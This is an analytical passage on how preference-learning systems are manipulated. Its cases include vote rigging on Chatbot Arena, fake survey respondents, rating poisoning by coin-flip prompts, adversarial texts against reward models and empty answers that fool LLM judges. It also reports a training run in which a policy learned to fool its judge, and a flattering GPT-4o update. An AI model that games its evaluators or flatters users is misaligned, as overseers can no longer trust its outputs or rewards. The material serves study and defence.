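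The scheme relies on people treating their own view as evidence about others' views. It also rewards collusion, because if everyone agreed to say "garden", each of them would collect €5. The more basic problem for societal preferences is that the reward is small, while people may have a large stake in the decision. In the example, a garden lover earns only 31 cents more by being honest than by lying. A shopkeeper whose trade depends on the market would gladly give up 31 cents to influence the decision. Peer prediction works best on paid annotators with no interest in the outcome, who have the least reason to lie strategically.

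### Acting out a preference

Many systems infer preferences from what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain people's behaviour, usually by assuming that they choose better actions more often. The common form of this assumption is the Bradley-Terry model applied to actions. Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that people act as they would if nobody were learning from them.

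Suppose a city decides which bus routes to keep by studying how residents travel. One resident makes 40 trips a month and would normally take the bus for 10 of them and drive for the other 30. The model would then score the bus below the car by log(30/10), about 1.10. If the resident takes the bus for 20 of the trips they would normally drive, the model scores the bus above the car by the same amount. The trip records are accurate, but the model's conclusion about what the resident prefers is false.

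Staging an action takes more time than giving a false answer in a survey. Suppose each extra trip costs the resident €2 in lost time, so 20 trips cost €40. If the route is worth €1,000 to them and the trips make it 5 percentage points more likely to survive, the expected gain is €50, which exceeds the cost. The time required discourages casual manipulation, but it favours people with time to spare, and it is negligible when the behaviour is a click or a few seconds of viewing.

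People can also hide a preference by refusing to buy something they want. For example, a shop might test a price of €8 on a customer who buys an item each week and would pay up to €10. If the customer accepts, the shop keeps charging €8, and over ten weeks the customer pays €20 less than they would have been willing to. If the customer refuses once, the shop lowers the price to €5, and the customer saves €45 over the remaining nine weeks. Economists call a similar pattern the ratchet effect, in which people conceal what they can do or afford because revealing it would bring them worse terms later. The customer has an incentive to refuse because the system uses past choices to set later prices, so someone making a single purchase has little reason to do this.

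Kleine Buening and colleagues' guarantees do not cover either case. Their median method extends to tasks with several steps, but the contributors still judge sequences of actions that the developer has fixed in advance. The bus rider and the shopper create the sequences themselves, so they control which evidence exists as well as what it appears to show.

Looking for unnatural behaviour is an unreliable defence, because honest people also change how they act when they know that a system is learning from them. Someone teaching a household robot to lay the table may place each fork with exaggerated care to make the correct position clear. A viewer may skip a film they would enjoy to avoid a month of similar recommendations. Exaggerating a real preference or hiding one breaks the same assumption that the bus rider breaks.

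## Fake accounts, rigged votes and false ratings

Ana could misreport her preferences only once, because the city knew who she was and gave her one ballot. Many systems that learn from the public have no such limit. If the city polled people on a website open to anyone with an email address, a supporter of plan B could overturn the 60 to 40 vote for plan A by opening 21 accounts. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many contributors. A median that resists one exaggerated report can still move when the same person submits 21.

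Researchers have studied such attacks most closely on Chatbot Arena, a website that has ranked language models by public vote since 2023. It later became LMArena and, as The Decoder notes, is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count towards the ranking, which comes from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the votes. The ranking estimates only the aggregate preference of the site's visitors, on the questions they choose to ask. Developers have a motive to cheat because a high rank brings them publicity and customers.

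The vote-rigging results below all come from simulations. The researchers replayed a copy of votes the site had published, with false votes added, and did not alter the live ranking.

### Recognising an anonymous model

To promote one model, an attacker first has to recognise its answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of doing this in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. One was to ask "Who are you?", which revealed the model's name or maker more than 90% of the time for all seven models they tested. However, Chatbot Arena discards votes on answers that name the model.

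The other way leaves no such trace. The attacker sends one prompt to many models in advance, collects their answers, and trains a classifier to pick out the target model's. Huang, Nasr and colleagues used 50 answers from the target and 50 from other models for each prompt, and gave the classifier only word counts. With well-chosen prompts, it was right more than 95% of the time for most of the 22 models. Prompts about mathematics or code, or in languages other than English, worked best. Using only the length of the answer, a classifier was right about 70% of the time. A model's own developer can identify its answers more easily, by logging every answer the model gives and looking for a match.

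Half the answers in these tests came from the target, so the 95% figure makes detection look more reliable than it would be on a real site. If a site picks evenly from 129 models, the target appears in only about 1.6% of battles. A classifier that wrongly flags 5% of other models' answers would then make more than six false detections for every correct one. The resulting votes would be spread over many models, so they would probably do the attacker little harm, but they would make the account look odd.

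Huang, Nasr and colleagues then replayed about 1.7 million votes with an attacker who votes only on recognising the target:

| Attacker's goal | Votes the model already had | False votes needed | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second place to first | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth place to first | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| First place to second | 14,514 | 557 | 35,000 |
| 129th place to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

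The attacker must wait for the target to come up, so they vote on few of the prompts they submit. This hinders the attack because a site can notice somebody who submits 45,000 prompts and votes on fewer than 700.

### Why votes between other models count

An attacker doesn't have to wait for the target to appear in a battle, because the target's rank also depends on battles between other models. Suppose the target has won 55 of 100 battles, all against a model called C, and a rival has won 60 of 100, also all against C. In the Bradley-Terry model, the target's score is log(55/45), or 0.20, above C's, and the rival's is log(60/40), or 0.41, above C's. The rival ranks higher, although the two have never met.

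The attacker now casts ten votes for C against the rival. The rival has then won 60 of 110 battles against C, so its score is only log(60/50), or 0.18, above C's. The target's record against C has not changed, so it keeps its lead over C and moves ahead of the rival without appearing in any of the ten battles. Ana exploited the same weakness when she promoted the car park to help the garden.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) built an attack that raises a target model's ranking. Their attacker identifies both models in every battle and considers four moves: a vote for either model, a tie, or no vote. The stronger version needs the site's past votes, which it uses to refit the scores for each move and pick the one that most improves the target's position relative to the model just above it. A simpler version needs only the public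 scores. It estimates the effect of each vote with the Elo formula from chess, which raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by more when the result is more surprising.

They tested both on about 1.7 million votes covering 129 models, treating 90% as history and the rest as votes that other people cast during the attack. Over 20,000 battles, an attacker who voted only in battles involving the target raised it by about four places on average, and one who used every battle raised it by about ten. When the target never appeared in a battle, the two versions still raised it by five and six places. Adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced the attacker's gain by about one place on average. Min and colleagues say that hundreds of rigged votes can improve a model's rank, but the gains of ten places took thousands.

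These tests assumed that the attacker knew the models' names in some or all battles. A more realistic simulation, with 25 models and about 23,000 votes, used a classifier to identify the models. The stronger version of the attack then gained about five places on average, and the simpler one about three. On answers from the live site, the classifier correctly identified 22 to 30 of 30 answers for each of three models, depending on the prompts.

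*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes an even simpler rule, in which the attacker votes for the target's answer whenever it appears and otherwise votes for the worse answer. The attacker has to recognise only the target, and the rule works because strong rivals lose points whenever they lose a battle they should have won. Adding up to 10,000 such votes to about 100,000 votes covering 55 models raised some models by as many as 15 places and could put any one of 15 models in the top five. Recalculating the scores to choose each vote raised some models by up to 20 places.

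Moving up two or three places took false votes equal to less than 2% of the total. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the data, so a larger vote is harder to rig, but only in that proportion. On the site's main text ranking, which has more than five million votes, 2% would be more than 100,000.

### Changing the candidates or the questions

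Fleisig and colleagues also tested two attacks that need no false votes. In the first, the attacker enters extra models. Adding ten copies of a well-chosen existing model raised the 19th-place model to fourth, although most gains were between one and seven places.

This attack depends on a flaw in the Bradley-Terry assumption that a single score per model explains every win rate. Real models do better against some opponents than their scores suggest. An attacker can add copies of an opponent that the target beats unusually often, which gives those results more weight. If the assumption held, the copies would only add results that the scores already predict, and the ranking would hardly move. A city that lets residents submit proposals could face the same problem if someone submitted ten versions of a weak plan that their favourite beats easily.

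Rankings can also shift without an attacker. When Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models from the data at a time, the remaining models moved by up to four places in the ranking. Removing the same number of battles at random accounted for only part of this movement.

In the second attack, the attacker chooses questions that suit the target model and votes honestly on the answers. Reka Core rose from 33rd place to 18th when the researchers added battles with Hungarian prompts. A moderator might notice so many Hungarian prompts, but choosing prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematics still produced gains of up to 14 places. A test for false votes cannot detect this attack because the votes are sincere. The remedy is to weight each kind of question, as a pollster would weight an unbalanced sample.

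Combining extra models with chosen prompts raised one model by 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models moved up more than ten.

### Two votes out of 57,477

How far an attacker can shift a ranking depends partly on how strongly the honest votes support it. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, tested this by looking for the smallest set of votes whose removal changes the top model. Their method estimates each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and refits the scores to check the result. Because of this check, every change it reports is real, but it can miss fragile rankings.

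Removing two votes from a set of 57,477 from Chatbot Arena moved one version of GPT-4 past another into first place. The two votes had recorded its losses to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

Upsets like these have so much influence because, as in DPO, the more a record contradicts the current scores, the more it shifts them. If a strong model is expected to beat a weak one 95% of the time, a loss by the strong model shifts the scores 19 times as much as a win. An attacker usually can't delete a favoured model's losses, but adding a few fake losses for its closest rival would have a similar effect.

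The other data sets put the result in proportion:

| Data | Records removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Basketball games (NBA) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. That may be right, but MT-bench also has only six models, and they found that rankings are more robust when scores are further apart. Careless voters probably don't explain all of the fragility, since removing a tiny share of basketball games also changes the top team, and nobody disputes who won a game. The test mainly detects near ties. Swapping two nearly equal options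 does little damage if the decision treats them as equal, but if a city will build only the plan in first place, the same two votes decide what it builds.

### Raising the price of a false vote

Huang, Nasr and colleagues measure a defence by how much it adds to the attacker's costs:

$$\text{cost}=\left\lceil\frac{N}{m}\right\rceil c_{\text{account}}+N\,c_{\text{action}}+c_{\text{detector}}$$

Here N is the number of prompts or votes the attacker needs, m is the number the site allows per account, and the other terms are the prices of an account, an action and the classifier. With no safeguards, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the attacker pays only for the classifier, about $440.

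A login raises the price of an account, and a rate limit reduces the number of prompts each account can submit. Suppose an account costs the attacker $5 and the site allows each account ten prompts. Moving the model in second place to first takes 45,000 prompts, so the attacker would need 4,500 accounts and $22,500. With a login but no rate limit, the attacker would need only one $5 account. If the site had a rate limit but no login, the attacker could get around the limit without spending anything, provided new accounts are free. Logins may also change who takes part, since some people will use the site differently when they can be identified.

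The site could also reject repeated prompts. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that training a new classifier for each one would cost about $2.20 per prompt, or $99,000 for the same attack. However, Min and colleagues trained one classifier that picked the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time on prompts it had never seen. An attacker with such a classifier could use a new prompt every time and avoid most of that cost.

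Another approach is to look for suspicious voters. Huang, Nasr and colleagues calculate how likely an account's votes would be if an ordinary visitor had cast them, and flag the account if fewer than 1% of simulated honest voters have votes as unlikely. This catches an attacker who votes at random whenever the target is absent, but misses one who follows the public ranking in those battles, because those votes look normal. It also flags about 1% of honest visitors, which would be 10,000 people on a site with a million voters.

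To catch the attacker who copies the ranking, the site could add random noise to the scores it publishes. Honest visitors base their votes on the answers they read, but the attacker's votes would reproduce the errors in the published scores, which the site could detect. More noise makes the attacker easier to catch but the ranking less useful to everyone else.

Min and colleagues tried to get past such defences. When they cast about 20% of the votes in their stronger attack normally, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the gain in rank shrank by less than 15%. The simpler version was hard to detect even without this change. An attacker who abstains whenever the target is absent was easier to counter. Suspending accounts that gave the same response in 100 consecutive battles removed 80% of that attacker's gain, but an attacker can avoid the rule by varying the responses.

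They also tested a filter on individual votes, which helps when an attacker spreads votes over many accounts. It discards any vote for a model whose chance of winning, based on the past record, is below a set limit. With the limit at 30%, the two attacks that use every battle still gained six or seven places, down from about ten. The filter also discards honest votes for unpopular options, so it protects the existing ranking against genuine changes of opinion as well as fraud. This is a serious side effect for any system meant to learn what people want.

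To defend against extra models, Fleisig and colleagues tested a version of the Bradley-Terry fit that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. It follows a variant of the Borda count used in Nauru, where a first place is worth one point, a second place half a point and a third place a third of a point. With this version, the largest gain from adding copies fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

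### The site's own account, and what has happened there

In early 2025, Chatbot Arena told Huang, Nasr and colleagues that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. They report that it already had safeguards including bot detection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and was adding a login and another test for bots. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since replaced, lists Sybil attacks as a concern and describes the planned login as optional, which offers little protection if votes from anonymous visitors count as much as those from logged-in users.

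The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), explains how the site selects and lists models but does not describe protections against fake accounts. Its FAQ invites visitors to vote as often as they like. The site may well have safeguards that it does not publicize, but outsiders cannot judge them. The site knew of no attacks, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because several of the simulated attacks were designed to look like ordinary voting.

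Under the published rules, a model can enter the ranking after 1,000 votes, although it usually collects more, and the site may show new models more often. Cheating is therefore probably easiest when a model launches, because each false vote carries more weight and the model comes up more often.

The clearest case of gaming on the live site involved real votes on a model that differed from the one people could download. In April 2025, the platform said that Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 it had entered was customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The platform released more than 2,000 battles for inspection, added the public version of the model, and tightened its policy.

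### Survey respondents who do not exist

Language models weaken the screening that companies use to keep careless respondents out of surveys. Surveys seem safer than an open website because of this screening and because the company recruits the respondents. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood described in the journal PNAS a program that answers online surveys as an invented person. It takes a plausible time to read each question, imitates mouse movements, and types its answers letter by letter, with mistakes and corrections. It passed 99.8% of attention checks, the questions that survey companies use to catch people who aren't reading.

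Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 false responses, costing about five cents each, would have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election. So few were needed mainly because the race was close. If 505 of 1,000 respondents favour one candidate and 495 the other, 11 false responses reverse the lead. If the split were 700 to 300, the attacker would need more than 400.

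A survey panel is an obvious source of a more representative sample of preferences than the visitors to a public website, but fake respondents can make the panel unrepresentative. Someone who can invent respondents can also invent their ages, incomes and home towns, and so place them in the groups that a survey company finds hard to recruit and therefore weights most heavily. If each response from such a group counts three times, 20 false responses have the same effect as 60 unweighted ones.

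### False groups on an opinion map

Polis, an online platform for public consultation, asks participants to agree or disagree with short statements written by other participants. It groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that appeal to every group. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans how a chatbot should behave, and trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. They recruited the participants through a survey company, which kept out casual troublemakers but meant the project depended on the company's ability to recognise real people.

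Looking for agreement across groups protects minorities from being outvoted, but it can give a small number of fake accounts a great deal of power. One of the scores that Polis uses multiplies the estimated rates of agreement in all the groups:

$$\text{score}=\prod_{g}\frac{A_g+1}{N_g+2}$$

where $N_g$ is the number of people in group g who voted on the statement and $A_g$ is the number who agreed. Suppose there are two groups of 500 residents, and 450 people in each agree that the square needs more trees. The score is about 0.81. An attacker now adds 50 accounts that all disagree. If the software puts them in a group of their own, the score is multiplied by 1/52 and falls below 0.02, even though 86% of all accounts still agree.

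If the same 50 accounts all support a new car park that only 150 people in each real group want, the car park scores about 0.09 and now ranks above the trees. If the software instead put the fake accounts into one of the existing groups, the score for trees would fall only to about 0.73. The attack therefore depends on the fake accounts being different enough from everyone else to count as a separate group.

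This example is calculated from the formula, not taken from an observed attack. A moderator might notice fifty accounts voting identically, or the software might not separate them from the real groups. But the example shows that a rule designed to respect minorities is especially sensitive to groups of fake accounts.

### From Tay to the thumbs-up button

Unlike the systems described so far, which collect opinions and then produce a result, some systems keep learning from their users after release. The best-known early failure is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Users bombarded it with racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day, blaming a coordinated attack. Some of the worst posts came from a feature that made Tay repeat whatever a user told it to say, so the case is better evidence that people will attack a public system as soon as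 they can than of how such attacks change a model.

Recommender systems, which suggest films, books or products, have dealt with false ratings for longer. If a book has 20 ratings that average 3 stars, ten fake five-star ratings raise the average to 3.67. A system that tailors its suggestions is harder to manipulate, because it may use only the ratings of readers with similar tastes. The attacker therefore makes each fake reader look typical by giving popular books their usual ratings, and then gives the target book five stars. Suppose the system predicts a reader's opinion from the 20 most similar profiles, which give the book 2 stars on average. If eight fake profiles replace eight real ones, the prediction rises to 3.2.

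Language-model companies also use ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. It later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this reward had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Nobody had attacked the system, but the episode confirms that ordinary users' ratings reached the training of a widely used model and could affect its behaviour.

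### One user's ratings and a shared model

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows how a user who can only approve or disapprove of a model's answers can still choose which statements the model writes for rating. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and to give a false statement for heads and a true one for tails. The attacker then gives the false statement a thumbs-up or the true one a thumbs-down, depending on which appears.

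The coin matters. If the model gives the false answer with probability p, the attacker gets to reward it in a share p of attempts. In a simple model with two possible answers, each reward pushes the underlying score up in proportion to 1 − p, because an answer that is already certain cannot become more likely. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to

$$p(1-p)$$

which is greatest at p = 0.5. Ordering the model to state the falsehood would bring p close to 1 and teach it almost nothing. Asked to flip the coin, GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time and a small Qwen model 47%.

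Hillel and colleagues simulated the rest on Zephyr-7B, a small open model. They mixed 200 malicious ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained the model with KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from separate good and bad ratings instead of comparisons. One falsehood concerned the "wag", an invented animal. The model chose the false description in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompt. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

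The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With up to 5,000 ratings, as many as 40% of them malicious, its answers reverted to what it had learned before the attack about wags and about the false financial news that the researchers also tried to plant. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were malicious, only 16% of its answers contained the falsehood. Choosing a statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, as the experiments with planted opinions also suggested.

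Insecure code was the exception. With 200 malicious ratings, the model omitted a standard security check in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is easier because the model can already write the code both ways, so the ratings only have to change which one it usually produces. If so, ratings may be better at shifting a system between views it already expresses than at teaching it new ones. That limit would do little to protect a system that learns social preferences, since most political opinions are already in its training text.

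Hillel and colleagues also varied the amount of honest data. This comes closer to testing whether the number or the share of false records matters than the experiments with poisoned comparisons do. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% before the attack. They conclude that the number of false records matters most. But the ordinary ratings came from a general data set and had little to do with the planted news, so the result may not hold for a question on which many people give feedback.

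The training method also affected the results. Hillel and colleagues describe the attack as comparably effective with DPO, but report an effect of only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in written answers. They did not test a commercial service, where a company might filter the ratings, limit how many it takes from each account, or give them little weight. With a limit of ten ratings per account, this attacker would need 20 accounts to submit 200 ratings, and a coin-flip prompt repeated across all of them would be easy to find.

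## Crafted texts that a trained preference model misjudges

Once a city has trained a reward model on its residents' comparisons, it may use the model to score plans that nobody has voted on. A plan's author can then word it to get a high score from the model rather than to appeal to residents. Unlike fake accounts and false ratings, which change what a system learns, this attack requires no access to the training data and can work even if all of that data is honest.

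The attack is possible because a reward model learns whatever features went with winning in its training data, including some that people never cared about. Suppose every winning plan in the city's data was detailed and stated a cost, no losing plan did either, and residents chose the winners for the detail. If the model gives detail a weight of a and a stated cost a weight of b, a winner outscores a loser by a + b. The comparisons therefore determine only the sum of the two weights. If that sum is 2, weights of 2 and 0 fit the data no better than 1 and 1. The usual penalty on large weights then favours the even split, because 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0².

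Adding an invented cost to a vague plan then raises its score by 1. The model predicts that 73% of residents would prefer the plan with the figure to the same plan without it, even if residents who read both would have no preference. More comparisons of the same kind would not correct the weights. Correcting them requires comparisons between plans that each have only one of the two features, such as a vague plan with a cost and a detailed plan without one. Honest contributors may rarely write such plans.

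### When a crafted text counts as a success

Let r be the reward model's score and h a measure of how people would judge the same text. Changing an answer y to a prompt x into another answer y′ is a successful attack if

$$r(x,y')>r(x,y)\quad\text{while}\quad h(x,y')\le h(x,y)$$

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) let y and y′ be any two answers to the same prompt and require people to judge y′ strictly worse. In experiments with a simulated judge instead of people, two similar answers sometimes met this condition by chance, so they added a stricter test. The crafted answer had to score above the average of an ordinary model's answers while its true score lay more than 1.96 standard deviations below that average.

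A preference model does not misjudge a crafted text if people also prefer that text. The version of Llama 4 that Meta customised for Chatbot Arena's voters probably raised both human preference (h) and the model's score (r), so a preference model that scored it highly would have predicted the votes correctly.

For a society, h is also hard to define. A rewording might make a plan slightly more attractive to most residents and much less attractive to a few. Whether the rewording counts as an attack then depends on how the city combines their judgements.

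### Rewording that changed Delphi's verdicts

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, has come closer than most systems to learning a society's values. Visitors described a situation in a few words and received a verdict such as "it's okay" or "it's rude". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the paper that introduced Delphi, describes a training set of 1.7 million examples drawn from existing collections of crowdworkers' judgements. The developers created many of the examples by negating, rephrasing or combining the originals, so people probably made fewer than 1.7 million separate judgements. According to The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021), the crowdworkers had to base their answers on what they thought were the moral norms of the United States. Delphi therefore learned what people believed about their society's values,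 which may differ from their own values.

Visitors soon found phrases that reversed Delphi's verdicts. Delphi rated drunk driving as wrong but "having a few beers while driving because it hurts no-one" as acceptable, and The Verge reports that adding "if it makes everyone happy" could get even genocide rated as acceptable. AI Weirdness' *Stealing a giraffe from the zoo?* describes the same effect with "if I really want to", which made Delphi rate crimes including murder as acceptable. Adding "without apologizing" had the opposite effect and made Delphi rate standing still as rude, perhaps because people usually mention a missing apology only when somebody expected one.

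Delphi labelled "having an abortion" okay and "aborting a baby" murder, but people may also react differently to the two phrases, so the change of verdict is not necessarily a misjudgement. Showing that Delphi was wrong would require asking comparable groups of people about each wording.

Delphi did well on its developers' own tests. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that its verdicts matched crowdworkers' judgements on 92.8% of unseen examples from the same collections, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. The developers also varied punctuation, capital letters and word forms in the training data so that these details would not affect the verdict. In another test, they added context to simple situations, and Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as people's. Because this context was meant to matter,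 the test could not show whether Delphi would ignore the kind of context visitors looked for, which should have made no difference.

### What Delphi's developers changed

The first response was to add warnings. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that the website added a disclaimer within days and soon afterwards made visitors tick three boxes before they could ask anything.

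The developers then selected 78,131 queries that visitors had typed into the public website, many of them about race, gender or other social identities, and had at least three annotators check Delphi's answer to each. They added the corrected answers to the training data to produce a new version, Delphi+. Jiang and colleagues compared the two versions on about 8,000 statements that a particular group of people has a particular human right. Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3% of the statements and Delphi+'s with 0.7%. When the statements said that a group "should have" the right, the figures were 0.2% and 0.1%. These results show less bias against some groups, but they do not show whether an added phrase is any less likely to change Delphi+'s answers.

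A second revision, Delphi-Hybrid, addresses wording more directly. It paraphrases a description, splits it into parts, and collects Delphi's verdict on each paraphrase and part. It also applies rules based on ten moral principles, such as "do not kill". An algorithm then looks for a large set of verdicts that do not contradict one another, and the majority in that set determines the final verdict. For "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi approved of the part about achieving a greater good, but the paraphrases and the rule against killing weighed against it, and the final verdict was negative. An attacker who adds a pleasant clause may change some of these verdicts without changing the majority.

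Accuracy rose modestly, by 3.7%, on morally charged queries from visitors that were difficult for Delphi, but fell by 2.0% on ordinary examples. The approach also has a drawback for anyone who wants a system to follow society's values, because the designers choose the principles that can overrule what the crowd taught it. Jiang and colleagues accept this, arguing that rules are needed to correct prejudices the crowd shares.

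In *Nature Machine Intelligence*, they conclude that learning from many people's judgements is promising, but that Delphi is "certainly" not ready to guide everyday moral decisions. Most of its annotators were educated, white Americans, and it handled other cultures unevenly. For example, it labelled eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive.

### AI judges that accept empty answers

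Delphi is now an old system, but newer models that judge text have a similar weakness. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested language models as judges of whether an answer matched a reference solution. They submitted ten answers without content, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and phrases that announce a solution without giving one. A human check is hardly necessary here, since none of these answers a question. On a benchmark of questions from many subjects, the judges accepted them at these rates:

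| Judge | Average over the ten answers | Most successful answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

These models all date from 2024 or 2025, and the figures vary by benchmark. On a second set of questions, o1 accepted one of the phrases 10.8% of the time. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such attacks, summarises the result as error rates of up to 80–90% in models including o1 and Claude 4, which greatly overstates those two models' error rates on the first benchmark.

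Larger models were often worse at judging empty answers, as with the two Qwen models. Zhao and colleagues found that asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several of its verdicts, did not reliably help and sometimes made the results worse. Voting removes random errors, but here the model tends to repeat the same mistake. Leaving the question out of the judge's instructions helped considerably, because the judge then only had to compare the answer with the reference. A judge of preferences could not work this way, because questions about what people want have no reference answer.

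Screening texts before they reach the judge is also unreliable. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports a test in which three detection methods missed between 40% and 100% of attacks. Two of the methods looked for text to which a language model assigns low probability, which would be little use against an attack written in ordinary sentences.

### A model trained to find the weak points

Delphi's visitors worked by trial and error. Bukharin and colleagues automated the search with Adv-RM, a method that trains one language model to write answers that a reward model overrates. The difficulty is that the attacking model cannot ask people about every answer it tries. Adv-RM uses a second reward model as a substitute, and looks for answers that the first scores highly and the second scores very low. The attacking model earns

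$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}r_1(x,y)-\lambda\,r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ r_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $r_1$ is the target, $r_2$ the second model, and T(x) the average score that the target gives an ordinary model's answers to the prompt. The constant C makes any answer below that average a failure.

The weight λ strongly affects whether the attack succeeds. Suppose the two models score one answer at 1 and −2, and another at 4 and 1. With λ at 1, both answers get a combined score of 3, although both models rate the second answer as good and differ only in how good. With λ at 10, the first gets 21 and the second −6, so training favours answers that the second model rates as bad. In a simulated setting, the attack met the stricter test of success for 93% of training prompts with unequal weights and for 16% with equal ones.

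Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that were among the best on a public benchmark at the time. Four annotators judged 50 samples per method without knowing which method had produced them, and two language models judged a larger set. The table gives the share of cases in which each judge considered the crafted answer worse than the one it beat:

| Reward model attacked | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
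|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Annotators judged that replacing words with synonyms succeeded in no more than 20% of cases on any of the three models. One model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly or not at all from one model to another, so an attacker would probably need many scores from the model they want to fool. A city could make this harder by not showing authors the score of each draft.

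The 24% in the table shows the risk of using AI judges to check reward models. A developer who relied on Llama 405B would have concluded that Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B resisted most of the attacks, but people considered 83% of them successful. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that crafted answers may fool the AI judge too. The two models also come from the same family, so they may make similar errors, though the experiment did not test this.

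### How a misjudgement becomes a lasting bias

An overrated plan may do limited harm if people can still reject it. The error is harder to undo when another model is trained on the first model's verdicts. Developers now use AI judges to label data because they cost less than human labelers, and Zhao and colleagues note that these judges often agree with people more than 80% of the time. But the remaining errors may not cancel out the way careless mistakes by many different people might.

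Suppose the city's reward model labels 100 new comparisons, each between a plan with an invented cost and the same plan without one. If it samples each winner from its own probabilities, the plan with the invented cost wins 73 times. A second model trained on these labels will give the invented cost a score of log(73/27), or about 1, the same false bonus as before. The first model gave weight to stated costs only because its data could not rule that out, but the second model's data includes 100 records that directly support it. An auditor reading those records would conclude that residents like to see a cost. If the first model always recorded the higher-scoring plan as the winner, the plan with the invented cost would win all 100 comparisons and the bias would grow.

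The data that Zhao and colleagues used suggest that errors do not always spread this way. Earlier researchers had trained a small judge on 160,000 answers labelled by Qwen2.5-72B. On the two sets of questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted one of the empty phrases 67% and 68% of the time, but the small judge accepted it only 0.5% and 11% of the time. A likely reason is that a model's blind spot affects its labels only when some of the texts it labels exploit that blind spot, and most of the 160,000 answers were real attempts.

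Texts that fool a judge model can come from an attacker, but they can also emerge from ordinary training. Zhao and colleagues discovered the weakness when a training run that used Qwen2.5-72B as the judge collapsed. The policy being trained began to answer every question with only a short opening phrase, although nobody had told it to deceive the judge. Its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and it moved far from the starting model. If a judge accepts an empty phrase 67% of the time, a policy that always gives the phrase earns an average reward of 0.67, while one that solves half the questions earns 0.5. Training therefore favours the phrase unless the penalty for drifting from the starting model is strong enough.

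A chatbot that answers every question with "Solution" is easy to notice, but one that attaches an invented cost to every proposal might seem diligent. If a developer then collected new comparisons on its answers and had an AI judge label them, the crafted texts and the mistaken labels would both enter the next round of training.

Human review may not fully prevent this. The annotators who corrected Delphi's answers saw its verdict first and changed it only if they thought it was wrong. This is quicker than judging from scratch, but people who are unsure may leave a model's answer as it is.

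### Training on the failures

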